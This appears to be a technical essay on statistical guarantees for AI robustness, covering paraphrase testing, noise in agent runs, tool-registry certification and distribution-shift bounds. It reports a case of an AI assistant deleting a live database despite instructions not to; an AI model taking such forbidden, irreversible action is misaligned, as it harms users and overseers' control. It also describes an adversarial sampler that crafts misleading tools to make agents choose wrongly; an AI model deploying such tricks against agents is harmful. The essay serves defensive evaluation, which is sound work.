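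These changes mostly keep the meaning. Three experts rated the *Brittlebench* paraphrases, and about 98% of their ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. For the typos, deletions, and split or merged words, an automatic judge found that only five of 2,400 altered questions had lost crucial information, in some cases because the change had damaged a phrase such as "greater than". Faghih and colleagues had people check about 1,250 pairs, and the checkers agreed with the filter on 92% to 98% of them, depending on the dataset. A stricter filter with several judges didn't change the conclusions.

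But an error of 2% to 8% is large compared with the failure rates that guarantees are meant to bound. A high automatic similarity score doesn't ensure that a paraphrase keeps the meaning, either. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), pairs of reworded instructions scored 0.93 out of 1 on a standard similarity measure, but people rated their equivalence at 76 out of 100.

People also disagree about which synonym swaps are acceptable. When two annotators judged them in a study by Chataigner and colleagues, their agreement was 0.23 for GPT-4o's rewrites and 0.16 for DeepSeek's, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They disagreed mostly about whether a sentence sounded natural. For a guarantee, people should judge whether the right answer is still the same, which is often easier to settle. The right answer can change even when the meaning doesn't. Morris and colleagues give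 the example of a classifier that dates English texts, for which replacing "why" with "wherefore" changes the correct label.

### How judge errors enter the bound

An automatic judge can accept a rewrite that has changed the answer or reject a sound one. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) measured both kinds of mistake for a panel of language models that checked translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language. Measured against the author's labels on 500 items, the panel caught 185 of 190 faulty translations (97.4%) but also flagged 102 of 310 sound ones, so only 64.5% of the items it flagged were faulty.

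Suppose a judge of paraphrases has the same error rates, and a generator produces 10,000 rewrites, 1,000 of which change the right answer. The judge accepts about 26 of those 1,000 and 6,039 of the other 9,000, so the right answer has changed in only 0.43% of the accepted rewrites. If the system fails on 1% of the accepted rewrites that keep the right answer, the measured failure rate will be close to 1%.

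The judge also discarded about 2,960 sound rewrites, which may be the more unusual ones. If the system fails on 5% of them, its failure rate over all sound rewrites is 2.3%. The image filter that discarded hard pictures had the same effect.

A lenient judge causes a different problem by accepting spoiled rewrites. For example, it might accept 400 of them along with 8,820 sound ones, on which the system's true failure rate is 1%. If the system correctly changes its answer on all 400, its measured failure rate will be 5.3%. If it wrongly keeps the old answer on them, the measured rate will be 0.96%, slightly below the true rate.

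To put these errors into the bound, let m be the measured failure rate, q the share of accepted rewrites whose answer has changed, r the share of sound rewrites that the judge rejects, and h the failure rate on those. The failure rate over all sound rewrites is at most

(1 − r) · m/(1 − q) + r · h.

With the strict judge and m = 1%, the first term is about 0.7%. If nobody tests the rejected rewrites, h could be 100%, and the bound is 33.6%. The tester can avoid the second term by making the filter part of the declared distribution, but the guarantee then excludes every sound wording that the filter rejects. In practice, m, q, r and h are all estimates, and each needs a confidence bound.

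If a model also scores the system's answers, its errors affect the measured failure rate. A scorer that misses 20% of wrong answers turns a true failure rate of 1.25% into a measured 1%. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* found that rewording a scorer's instructions can change its verdicts, so the tester should fix the instructions in advance and compare the scorer's verdicts under that exact wording with people's.

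### Choosing generators and reporting the results

Requests written by users are the best evidence of how users word them. Some users in the logs ask for the same thing twice, but many do so because the first answer was bad, so these repeats overrepresent difficult cases. An engineer can also describe a situation to several people, preferably with pictures, and ask each of them to write the request. Showing them an existing message would encourage them to copy its wording.

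A few hundred such requests are too few to bound a very low failure rate, but they can show whether a generator's rewrites are too easy. The engineer should run the system on both the requests and the generated rewrites, and compare the failure rates for each type of rewording. The engineer can then correct the largest gaps by instructing the generator to make the changes users actually make, such as leaving out the greeting or adding a story.

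It helps to use at least two generators from different developers and a separate model as the judge. Faghih and colleagues used the same model to write and to judge, so the judge may miss the writer's mistakes, although they added a second filter and human checks. The number of rewrites per text also matters. With one rewrite per problem, Thakur and colleagues would have found only 30% of the problems whose result changed under their full set of rewordings. With ten, they would have found 93%.

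People should then check random samples of both the accepted and the rejected rewrites. They should answer each rewrite without seeing the original, as in the image audit, or at least say whether its right answer has changed. Asking them whether the two texts are similar is a poor substitute. Morris and colleagues point out that people may call two sentences similar even when a one-word difference reverses the meaning. The sample also has to be large enough. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* inspected 50 paraphrases and found none with a changed meaning, but if those were a random sample, the 95% upper bound on the rate of changed meanings is still 5.8%.

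The report should give a separate result for each generator, with the model version, instructions, temperature, filter and number of rejected rewrites. In the customer-message example, suppose the tester draws a new message for every rewrite. The system fails on 24 of 3,000 rewrites from generator A, so the upper bound on the failure rate is 1.1%. It fails on 108 of 3,000 from generator B, for a bound of 4.2%, and on 18 of 400 rewordings by users, for a bound of 6.6%. Averaging the two generators' failure rates would give 2.2%, about half the 4.5% rate on users' rewordings.

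## Noise in what agents see and do

A misread request does more damage when the model acts on it. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a search engine, a calendar or a payment system. It reads what each tool returns before deciding what to do next. Suppose a garbled tool result turns 12 May into 21 May while an agent is booking a trip. The agent then searches for flights on the 21st, and every later result is accurate but for the wrong day.

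A tester therefore can't prepare all the noisy inputs in advance, as one can with photographs. What the agent reads at step 10 depends on what it did at step 9, and a tool that it never calls cannot time out. The perturbation model has to be a rule that produces noise at each step from what has happened so far. In the smoothed formula, the base input x becomes the task together with the starting state of the environment, and one run counts as one trial:

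smoothed failure probability = maxₓ P[a run that starts from x fails].

The probability covers the noise at every step and the agent's own random choices.

### Where noise can enter

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentNoiseBench*, distinguish noise from users and noise from tools. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, use a finer division and link each of their 22 kinds of noise to a reported software bug or a published study. In one of the bugs, two servers offered tools with the same name, and the agent's software froze. For a guarantee, it helps to separate five entry points, because an engineer needs different records to measure each one:

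| Entry point | Example | Where to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | A user leaves out an account number | Request logs |
| Tool descriptions | A description no longer matches what the tool does | Copies of the tool list over time |
| Tool results | A price is out of date or a field is missing | Comparison with the source records |
| Environment state | A colleague moves a file during the run | Server and file logs |
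| The agent's own actions | A payment goes through twice after a timeout | Transaction records |

An agent's choices also vary when nothing around it changes. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task, at temperature 0 where the provider allowed it. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on some runs.

Errors in the environment tend to come in bursts. If a service is down at step 3, it is probably still down at step 4, so a simulation that draws each error independently makes retrying look more effective than it is. A better simulation draws the start and length of each outage from the logs.

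In the early 2020s, researchers extended randomized smoothing to reinforcement learning policies, which learn by trial and error which action to take. They added Gaussian noise to every observation and derived guarantees on the total reward that hold if an attacker's changes over a whole episode stay within a Euclidean limit. The proof must cover an attacker who sees the earlier steps before choosing the next change. These guarantees suit controllers that read pixels or joint angles. A language agent mostly reads text, tool descriptions and database records, to which Gaussian noise doesn't naturally apply.

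### From steps to whole runs

If each step succeeds with probability 99% and the steps are independent, a 50-step run succeeds with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, and a 100-step run with probability of about 37%.

Steps are rarely independent, and *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) proves that multiplying perfectly calibrated step probabilities can overestimate or underestimate the success rate of the whole run. If each of 50 steps succeeds 99% of the time, the run's success rate can be anywhere from 50% to 99%. It is 99% if the agent fails on the same 1% of tasks at every step, and 50% if no run has more than one failure, because each step then fails in a different 1% of runs.

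The dependence arises partly because each step builds on the earlier ones, as *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) notes. Some inputs are also hard at every stage. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) traced the remaining dependence between its system's stages to this shared difficulty rather than to their use of the same model.

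When every step of a run has to succeed, failures that occur together cause fewer runs to fail. But they make safeguards that back each other up less effective. Two monitors that each miss 1% of harmful actions would together miss one in 10,000 if their errors were independent, but they could miss one in 100 if they miss the same actions.

Step probabilities can be combined without assuming independence. The failure probability of a run is at most the sum of the failure probabilities of its steps, here 50%. One can also multiply the success probabilities if each is a worst case, not an average over ordinary steps. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) shows that 0.99⁵⁰ is a valid lower bound on the run's success probability if the next step succeeds with at least 99% probability from every safe state, whatever happened before.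 This condition amounts to a smoothed guarantee for a single step, with the current state as the base input.

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) bounds each tool's failure rate with the exact binomial method. It then allows for correlated errors when bounding the probability that a run breaks a given policy. An engineer who can test enough whole runs doesn't need these formulas. By the 3/n rule, 300 independent runs without a failure bound the failure rate of a run at 1%, however strongly the steps within each run depend on one another.

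### Tools that outsiders add

Many agents choose their tools from a registry, a directory to which outside publishers can add entries. Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025), in *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, measured how added tools affect the choice. Their method, LLMCert-T, treats the agent as a black box and draws the additions from a declared distribution. In the main setting, one run works as follows:

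1. Draw a user request and add five tools to a pool of 300.
2. A search program picks the ten tools that best match the request, and a language model chooses one of them.
3. A judge, which is also a language model, decides whether the chosen tool can do what the user asked.
4. Another language model replaces the five added tools with new ones, taking into account what the agent chose.
5. The choice and the replacement repeat for ten rounds, and the run passes only if the agent chose a suitable tool in every round.

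Yeon and colleagues carried out 1,000 runs, each with a new draw of the request and the tools. The runs are independent, although the rounds within each run are not, so the exact binomial method applies to the number of passes.

In the central test, the added tools look relevant or trustworthy but don't do the job. With Llama 3.1 8B choosing, about 18% of runs passed, which gives a 95% upper bound of 20% on the success rate. The other three models had similar bounds. Without added tools, the four models chose a suitable tool 71% to 77% of the time.

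The bound was also 0.20 when near-copies of suitable tools crowded the shortlist. It was 0.65 when the added tools asked for more permissions than the user had, 0.73 when their descriptions tended to provoke a refusal, and 0.75 when they served a related but different purpose.

The figures of above 0.7 and 0.20 aren't directly comparable, because the first is for one choice and the second requires ten good choices in a row. Yeon and colleagues give no ten-round figure without added tools. That figure would also be above 0.7 if the model always made the same choice for the same request, but at most 0.07 if its errors were independent between rounds. In the one-round results, which are easier to interpret, Llama's upper bound fell from 0.81 without added tools to 0.50 with them, so the added tools did considerable harm.

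The bound was 0.30 after five rounds and 0.20 after ten. If the rounds were independent, a 50% success rate per round would leave only 0.1% of runs intact after ten. An agent that gets through the first round is evidently much more likely to get through the next.

Even with a suitable tool guaranteed to be on the shortlist, the ten-round bound rose only to 0.43, so the search program was not the only cause of failure. None of five published kinds of defence raised the bound above 0.30. All four models had only 4 to 14 billion parameters, so the figures may not hold for the leading models of 2026.

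### How far the number depends on the sampler

Yeon and colleagues also tried two ways of generating tools that ignore the agent's choices, with the same number of queries. The upper bounds on success after ten rounds were:

| How the sampler produces new tools | Misleading tools | Near-copies | Excess permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| In reaction to the agent's last choice | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
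| By altering the previous tool, without seeing the choice | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.79 |
| By picking the best of several candidates, without seeing the choice | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.86 |

On the test with misleading tools, the same agent has a bound of 0.20 or 0.43, depending on the sampler. The number of added tools affects the bound as much. With the reactive sampler, the bound was 0.39 with one added tool per round, 0.20 with five and 0.09 with ten.

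Bounds from different samplers can't be compared for tightness, because each sampler defines a different success probability, though Yeon and colleagues describe the reactive sampler's bounds as tighter. They also argue that undirected sampling would waste most trials, because few of the tools would reach the shortlist. That is a good reason to use the reactive sampler to find weaknesses, but it doesn't show how often publishers produce such tools.

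Whether a reactive sampler still counts as noise depends on how noise is defined. The binomial bound requires only that the rule is fixed in advance and that every run starts afresh, and this sampler meets both conditions. Ordinary noise can also react to the agent, as when a tool times out because the agent called it. But this sampler is instructed to produce a tool more persuasive than the one the agent last chose, so its reactions are aimed at making the agent fail.

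The bound of 0.20 therefore describes the agent's success against one attacker, who follows a fixed strategy with some randomness. A better attacker could push it lower. The setting is realistic for a registry where publishers can watch what agents choose and revise their entries within the same task. If publishers can't do this, a sampler that doesn't react is a better model.

Yeon and colleagues also tested an intermediate case, in which they generated tools against one model, froze them and used them on another. This resembles the situation of a publisher who can practise on a public model but can't observe the deployed one. The upper bounds ranged from 0.32 to 0.55.

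All of these are upper bounds on success, so they can show that a system is unsafe but not that it is safe. A bound of 0.20 means, at 95% confidence, that the agent fails in at least 80% of such runs. A bound of 0.75, taken alone, is compatible with any lower success rate, including zero. An agent that passed all 1,000 runs would get an upper bound of 1, which is compatible with every possible success rate.

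Deciding whether to deploy requires a lower bound on the success rate, which the same runs can provide. With 180 passes in 1,000 runs, the bound is about 0.16; if all 1,000 had passed, it would be 0.997. Both bounds apply only to tools drawn from the declared distribution.

### How much other noise lowers success

Most studies of agents under noise report average scores without a bound, but they cover more of the places where noise can enter. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 25 tasks from each of two collections, one of professional work in banking, consulting and law and the other of tasks in ordinary software applications. It altered the user's request, the written procedures, the notes carried over from earlier work or the tool descriptions, each time by removing information, adding something irrelevant or introducing an error.

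With noise, the average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 (21.8%) on the professional tasks and from 25.0 to 18.4 (26.4%) on the software tasks. A model's score without noise was a poor predictor of how much it lost. On the professional tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 88.0 to 47.0, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 84.0 to 80.3.

In one failed run, the agent had to calculate the value added by an acquisition, which was (17.1 − 4.5) × 466, or about 5,872 million dollars. The alteration removed 17.1 from the agent's notes, although the figure still appeared twice in a presentation the agent could search. The agent looked up only the 466, multiplied it by 4.5 and reported 2,097 million. Xu and colleagues examined 30 failures of one model, and in 27 of them the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong.

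These losses don't estimate how often everyday errors cause failures, because the prompt for writing the alterations specifies changes that a careless agent would follow and a careful one would notice, and all 12 combinations of source and type have equal weight. Each agent ran only once on each version of a task. If an agent solves a task 80% of the time with or without the alteration, 20% of its clean successes will be followed by a failure on the altered version. Running each version once doesn't bias the average scores, but some of the 30 failures may be unrelated to the alterations.

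AgentPerturb also leaves out errors in what tools return during a run, and combinations of noise. Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ToolRobustBench*, tested both with seven models and 16 simulated tools. The models succeeded on 97.9% of unaltered tasks, and on 86.9%, 72.4% and 49.1% under light, medium and heavy noise. The place where the noise entered made a large difference:

| Where the noise entered | Average success |
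|---|---|
| Tool names and descriptions | 91.8% |
| The user's request | 77.3% |
| Errors while the tool runs | 68.8% |
| The returned result | 45.5% |

Two kinds of noise together usually did more harm than either alone. For the medium-strength combinations tested, the average success rate was 44.8%, compared with 62.1% under the more harmful of the two kinds alone. Testing one kind of noise at a time can therefore make an agent look more reliable than it is.

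The low figure for returned results is partly due to a flaw in the noise. When Zheng and colleagues removed a lot of evidence from the results, a person could recover at least part of the answer in only seven of 20 cases, yet the scoring still expected the original answer. When the answer can't be recovered, a good agent should report that information is missing or call the tool again. ToolRobustBench covers only a single tool call, so it doesn't test whether an agent would recover that way or let the error spread.

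The frequency of the noise matters as much as its kind. Zhou and colleagues made every first tool call return an error, and accuracy fell by about 30 percentage points on average. Rabanser and colleagues injected faults with a probability of 20%, and most of the models they tested scored nearly as well as they did without faults. An error that lowers accuracy by 30 points when it always occurs would lower it by only six if it affected one task in five. The second study also used newer and larger models, so the rate may not explain the whole difference. The researchers chose the rate in both studies, but a guarantee for a deployed agent needs the rate from that agent's logs.

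### A set of errors instead of a distribution

When nobody knows how probable each error is, a guarantee can instead cover every error in a stated set. *CAGE* (Delattre, Wang and Cao, 2026) applies this approach after a tool returns a record and the agent proposes an action. It assumes that the record may have one wrong label and that its numbers may be off by a limited amount. The action goes ahead only if the rules would permit it for every record consistent with those assumptions. Otherwise, a person reviews it.

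In their example, a record shows a risk score of 0.46 labeled as coming from a credit check, and the agent proposes to approve a payment. The rules allow scores up to 0.60 from a credit check but only up to 0.52 from a sanctions screen, and the true score may be up to 0.10 higher than recorded. The payment is still within the rules if only the label is wrong, since 0.46 is below 0.52, or if only the number is wrong, since 0.56 is below 0.60. If both are wrong, the score of 0.56 exceeds the sanctions limit of 0.52, and the payment should not go ahead. Checking labels and numbers separately would miss this, just as separate certificates for text and images can miss a combined attack.

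CAGE avoids the problem by checking the full range of numbers under every possible label. When a computer could evaluate the rules exactly, CAGE approved 57% of ordinary decisions in one dataset and 46% in another without human review. Versions that learned the rules from examples approved 2% to 14%.

To set the limits, Delattre and colleagues broke their own software in seven ways and measured the resulting errors. In the faults the certificate is meant to cover, one label was wrong, and 95% of the numerical errors were below 0.10. But for the same bank card, the numerical error exceeded the limit once the data were about ten seconds old. As the researchers accepted older records, the share of wrong approvals rose from 1.8% to 7.1%, because more true values fell outside the set.

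A certificate of this kind covers one decision. It doesn't cover the agent's choice of tools or errors that build up over a run. Delattre and colleagues did not measure how often such faults occur in deployed agents. To bound the risk over a whole run, an engineer has to add up each decision's probability that a record falls outside the set. If that probability is 0.1% per decision, the total over 50 decisions can reach 5%.

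### Actions that cannot be undone

Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. They treat safety as a separate requirement and leave it out of their overall reliability score, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% could still have a good average.

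The specification for a run should make the same distinction. A run can pass despite correctable mistakes, as long as the agent finishes the task. But a single action that exposes private data or destroys the only copy of a file should make the whole run a failure, even if the agent completes everything else.

Yeon and colleagues define failure in two ways. Their main test fails a run at the first unsuitable choice, which they consider right for destructive actions. Retrying would not help, for example, after an agent had deleted a database. For other tasks, they let the agent try again. With misleading tools and a single round, the upper bound on success rose from 0.50 to 0.70 when the agent had two retries and could see the results of its earlier attempts.

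The engineer should list the irreversible actions before testing, and run the tests on a copy of the environment, where a deletion does no harm. Changes to the system can shorten the list. A backup makes a deletion reversible, and a delay before a payment leaves time to cancel it. The test should also include noise in these protections, since a backup may fail during the same outage that confused the agent.

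The result also depends on the length of the run, because small risks at each step add up, as they do when an attacker retries. A guarantee from tests of 50-step runs therefore doesn't cover an agent that runs overnight and takes many more steps.

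## Guarding against a wrong choice of distribution

The guarantees so far hold for one declared distribution, and often nobody can show that it is the right one. With misleading tools, for example, changing the sampler moved the bound on an agent's success from 0.20 to 0.43. An engineer who can't defend a single distribution can try to bound

max over Q in a family of P[the system fails on an input drawn from Q],

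where the family contains every distribution that deployment might plausibly follow. One can define the family by limiting how much more likely any input becomes or how far inputs move, or let a program search it for its most harmful member.

### Limiting how much more likely any input becomes

Let P be the tested distribution and Q the one in deployment. Suppose that for every set A of inputs,

Q(A) ≤ K · P(A).

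The inputs on which the system fails form one such set, so the failure rate in deployment is at most K times the tested rate. With K = 20, a tested bound of 0.1% becomes 2%. Promising 0.1% in deployment would require a tested bound of 0.005%, or about 60,000 draws without a failure instead of 3,000. No smaller factor than K is valid if only the tested failure rate is known, because Q may put all its extra weight on the failures.

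With K = 20, deployment may consist entirely of one kind of input, provided that kind made up at least 5% of the test. If 0.1% of the test photographs were failures, and all of those were among the 5% taken at night, a camera used only at night would fail 2% of the time.

The customer messages from the section on paraphrases give a smaller K. Casual rewordings made up 30% of generator B's output and 55% of the users' rewordings, a ratio of 1.83, the highest for any type. If rewordings of the same type are alike in both, K is 1.83. The system failed on 3.6% of B's rewrites, so it fails on at most 6.6% of the users' rewordings. The true figure was 4.4%. Knowing the failure rate for each type tightens the bound to 6.0%, the failure rate of the most harmful mix that K = 1.83 allows. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) develops statistical estimates of this kind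 for models already trained.

### Smooth adversaries

The same condition appears in modern smoothed analysis. *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty, 2021) lets an adversary choose any distribution whose density is at most K times that of the uniform distribution. The paper writes K as 1/σ, but its σ is not the noise strength, which is what σ means here. In the example on a line, K is 1/(2σ) and the failure region has width 0.01, so their product is the smoothed value, 0.01/(2σ).

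The smooth adversary is more flexible than that noise. If ten failing slivers of width 0.001 were evenly spaced along the whole line, noise with σ = 0.05 could reach only about one of them from any base input, and the system would fail 1% of the time. A smooth adversary with K = 10 can spread its probability over all ten and still cause a 10% failure rate.

The adversary may also choose each distribution after seeing the earlier inputs and the algorithm's responses. For a system that doesn't change, this doesn't raise the limit on the average number of failures, because the failure rate at each step is still at most K times the tested rate. With K = 20 and a tested rate of 0.1%, 1,000 inputs cause at most 20 failures on average.

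The problem is harder when a system learns as it goes, because its failures then depend on what has happened. Haghtalab and colleagues handle this by hiding the adversary's inputs among independent ones. Suppose the adversary wants a random input from a set that covers 1/K of the domain. Draw k uniform inputs and give the adversary one of those that landed in the set. None of them lands there with probability (1 − 1/K)ᵏ. Over T steps, all of the adversary's inputs are therefore among kT independent draws, except with probability at most

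T(1 − 1/K)ᵏ.

Setting k = 225 brings this below 1% when K = 20 and T = 1,000. If 225,000 independent draws are unlikely to contain many inputs of some harmful kind, then the adversary's 1,000 inputs are also unlikely to contain many.

One application is a program that learns a cut-off on a line. A worst-case adversary can make the program wrong every time by choosing points in the remaining gap between the known "yes" and "no" answers. A smooth adversary can't aim at an ever narrower gap. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that, against a smooth adversary, the number of extra mistakes compared with the best fixed cut-off grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds and depends on K only through a logarithm.

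Adaptivity isn't always this harmless. *Smoothed Analysis of Dynamic Graph Algorithms* (2025) cites work on spreading information through changing networks, where an adaptive adversary slows the process far more than one that fixes its changes in advance. Anyone testing agents also has to distinguish a limit on each step from a limit on the whole run. If some outcome at each step of a 50-step run can be 1.1 times as likely as in the test, a whole run can be 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, times as likely.

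### Inputs that the test could never produce

If some inputs can occur in deployment but have zero probability in the test, no finite K satisfies the condition. Generator A never added irrelevant context to a message, but 20% of the users' rewordings did. Tests with Generator A therefore give no bound on the users' failure rate, however low the tested failure rate is. The remedy is for the test to include at least a small share of every kind of input that anyone expects.

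For images, K can be enormous even when the two distributions look the same. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) study a two-sided version of the condition in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*. Statisticians use this version when comparing treated and untreated patients. They point out that two different Gaussians never satisfy it, because far enough into the tails, one becomes arbitrarily more likely than the other. A guarantee needs the limit in only one direction, which Gaussian noise can satisfy if the deployment noise is narrower than the tested noise. But for a 224 by 224 image, reducing σ by 1% makes the unaltered image about 10⁶⁵⁷ times as likely as it is under the tested noise.

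K is therefore more useful for a few summaries of the input, such as the time of day or the type of camera. D'Amour and colleagues show that a limit on the summary is enough if the two populations differ only through it. Treating rewordings of the same type as alike relies on this assumption.

Evidence can refute a claimed K. If a detector flags 30% of deployment inputs and 1% of tested inputs, K is at least 30, allowing for sampling error. If K limits the ratio in both directions, D'Amour and colleagues' result implies that no classifier can separate equal numbers of tested and deployment inputs with accuracy above K/(K + 1), which is 95.2% for K = 20. A detector's failure to separate them doesn't confirm K, because a better detector might succeed.

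### Limiting how far inputs move

A family defined by a distance between distributions can cover inputs that the test never produced. The family consists of all distributions within a distance ε of P, and is often called a ball. The Wasserstein distance between P and Q is the smallest average distance within pairs that can be achieved by pairing inputs from P with inputs from Q. Brightening every photograph by 0.01 and brightening a tenth of them by 0.1 both produce distributions at most 0.01 from the original.

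Such a ball is very demanding for an ordinary classifier. If most inputs have a failure within a distance r, Q can spend its whole budget on moving a share ε/r of the inputs onto failures. Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, derives a general upper bound that, for a plain count of failures, becomes

tested failure rate + ε/r,

where r is the distance from a correctly handled test input to the nearest failure, at its smallest over the test set. If r is 0.02, an average movement of 0.01 adds 50 percentage points. Chu also shows that letting every input move by up to ε, each in its own worst direction, gives the usual worst-case failure rate. The Wasserstein ball includes all of those shifts and others, so a guarantee over it is at least as hard to achieve as adversarial robustness at the same distance.

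The bound is tighter if the failure probability changes slowly. If it can't rise by more than L per unit of distance, the failure rate over the ball is at most the tested rate plus Lε. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) takes L from programs that prove limits on how fast a network's output can change. Estimating L from average gradients at the test inputs is easier, but as Chu warns, the result is an approximation for small ε, not an upper bound.

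Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, used noise to make the failure probability change slowly. Their system adds noise once to each input and returns the model's answer, without a vote. If two inputs are a distance d apart, their noisy copies overlap so much that the system's accuracy on them differs by at most

ψ(d) = erf(d/(2√2σ)),

where erf is the error function and the noise is Gaussian. Because ψ flattens out as d grows, the average loss over all pairs is at most ψ of the average distance. The accuracy of the system therefore falls by at most ψ(ε) anywhere in the ball. At σ = 0.5, a system with 90% accuracy under its own noise has these guarantees:

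| Average movement ε | Largest loss of accuracy | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.0 points | 86.0% |
| 0.1 | 8.0 points | 82.0% |
| 0.25 | 19.7 points | 70.3% |
| 0.5 | 38.3 points | 51.7% |

This bound is poorly suited to very rare failures because it adds the loss to the failure rate, rather than multiplying the rate as K does. To keep a tested rate of 0.1% below 2%, the average movement must be no more than about 0.024.

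### Choosing the distance

The distance doesn't have to be Euclidean. For CIFAR-10 photographs, Kumar and colleagues measured colour shifts by how many times the red, green and blue values double or halve. They also certified changes in brightness and saturation, and rotations of the hue. They drew the hue rotation uniformly from the full circle, so every rotated version of a photograph had the same distribution of noisy copies. The guaranteed accuracy therefore didn't fall with distance, just as the adversary's choice made no difference on the line at σ = 0.5.

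Certifying a whole distribution took about 25 seconds with 100,000 samples. However, the certificate covers average accuracy and doesn't show that the answer for any particular photograph is stable. An attacker may use the whole budget on the vulnerable photographs.

The method also assumes that the right answer stays the same, because it treats inputs with different labels as infinitely far apart. If dogs are twice as common in deployment as in the test, the shift therefore lies outside every ball, even if each photograph of a dog looks just like those in the test. A density ratio handles that shift with K of about 2. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed distances may not suit changes such as weather patterns, facial expressions or user preferences.

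Choosing ε from data is also hard. Chu notes that the radius needed to cover the true distribution from N samples shrinks only as N^(−1/n) in n dimensions. With three colour parameters, halving the radius takes eight times as many samples. If photographs varied independently in all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, halving it would take about 10⁹²⁵ times as many.

Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, allow small and large changes separately. Every input may move by up to ε, and a share ρ may become anything at all. They apply this to systems that return a set of possible answers. Each possible answer gets a score for how badly it fits, and the set contains the answers with scores up to a threshold q. If F(s) is the share of tested inputs whose right answer scores at most s, then the worst share of inputs for which the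 set contains the right answer is

F(q − ε) − ρ.

Here ε is the largest movement in the score. A limit on how fast the score changes with the input converts a bound on the input's movement into a bound on the score's. If 95% of right answers score below q, 93% score below q − ε, and ρ is 2%, then the guaranteed share below q is 93% − 2% = 91%. This family includes inputs that the test could never produce, and both parameters have a plain meaning. But the bound on the failure rate can't be lower than ρ, so a bound of 0.1% requires near certainty that unfamiliar inputs will make up less than one in 1,000.

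### Searching for the most harmful distribution

If no formula gives the maximum over a family, a program can look for harmful members. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, define a model's robustness at an input x with label y as

min over ω in the family of P[f(x + δ) = y], where δ comes from ω.

Every distribution ω in the family must keep its changes within a stated budget. The worst case is the lowest rate of correct answers that the family can approach. A small network searches the family by outputting the settings of a mixture of Gaussians. The program draws a coarse pattern from this mixture, enlarges it smoothly to the size of the image and limits the change to each colour value. Training adjusts the network to reduce the classifier's lead for the right answer. The evaluation then draws fresh noise for test images and counts how often the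 answer stays correct.

For a ResNet18 classifier on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 16/255 per value and scores relative to accuracy on clean images, the results were:

| Source of the changes | Answers that stay correct |
|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 97.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 95.3% |
| Laplace noise | 95.1% |
| Learned distribution | 76.3% |
| Strongest attack | 0% |

An engineer who assumed uniform noise would have expected about 3% of answers to change, but the search found noise within the same budget that changed about 24%. A version of the classifier trained against attacks scored 95.6% under the learned distribution and 51.5% under the strongest attack. But its accuracy on clean images was 72.4%, compared with 87.7% for the original classifier.

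### The ordering theorem and its limit

Wang and colleagues prove that

adversarial robustness ≤ minimum over the family ≤ probabilistic robustness under any member.

The right-hand inequality holds because a minimum can't exceed any of the values it is taken over. The left-hand inequality holds because random changes within the budget can't do more harm than the worst change. If the family is unrestricted, it includes the distribution that always produces the worst change, so its minimum equals adversarial robustness, which would be 0% for the classifier above.

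A limit K on the density prevents any allowed distribution from concentrating on a tiny failure region. Requiring smooth densities does not, because a narrow enough bell curve fits almost entirely inside any failure region that has some width. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the restrictions come mainly from the coarse patterns and the small network. These restrictions are convenient for the search, but no one has shown that perturbations from real cameras or users satisfy them.

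### What the dependency settings reveal

A second theorem compares noise that may adapt to the input with noise that may not. Choosing the worst distribution separately for each image does at least as much harm as choosing one for all of them. Noise that may depend on both the image and its label should therefore give the lowest robustness, and noise that depends on neither should give the highest. With seven Gaussians in the mixture, the search found:

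| What the noise may depend on | Up to 4/255 | Up to 8/255 | Up to 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 97.5% | 91.1% | 73.3% |
| Label | 95.6% | 86.5% | 64.9% |
| Image | 98.7% | 95.0% | 84.2% |
| Image and label | 96.8% | 91.0% | 76.3% |

At every budget, the lowest estimate is for noise that depends only on the label, and the highest is for noise that depends only on the image. These results contradict Wang and colleagues' conclusion that stronger dependency consistently gives lower estimates.

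The theorem still holds, because it concerns true minima and the table reports what a search found. A network that takes the image as input can produce the same noise for every image, so the true minimum for image-dependent noise at 16/255 is at most 73.3%, not 84.2%. Similarly, noise that may depend on both the image and the label can copy noise that depends only on the label, so the headline figure of 76.3% should be 64.9% or lower.

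Other results suggest that the search stopped early. On a small subset of CIFAR-10, the figure for a mixture of three Gaussians fell from 39% after 100 rounds of training to 31% after 300 and 25% after 500. The main experiments used only 50 rounds. When the researchers removed the enlargement step and searched over full-size patterns, label-dependent noise reached 36.9%. They left this version out of the main experiments because training was unstable and took a lot of computation.

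An imperfect search can only overstate robustness, because the true minimum over the family is at least as low as the value the search finds. Apart from sampling error, the search can prove that some distribution in the family causes at least a certain failure rate, but it can't prove that no distribution causes a higher one. Wang and colleagues present their measure as a lower bound, showing how robust a model is "at least", which is true of the measure as defined but not of the estimate a search produces.

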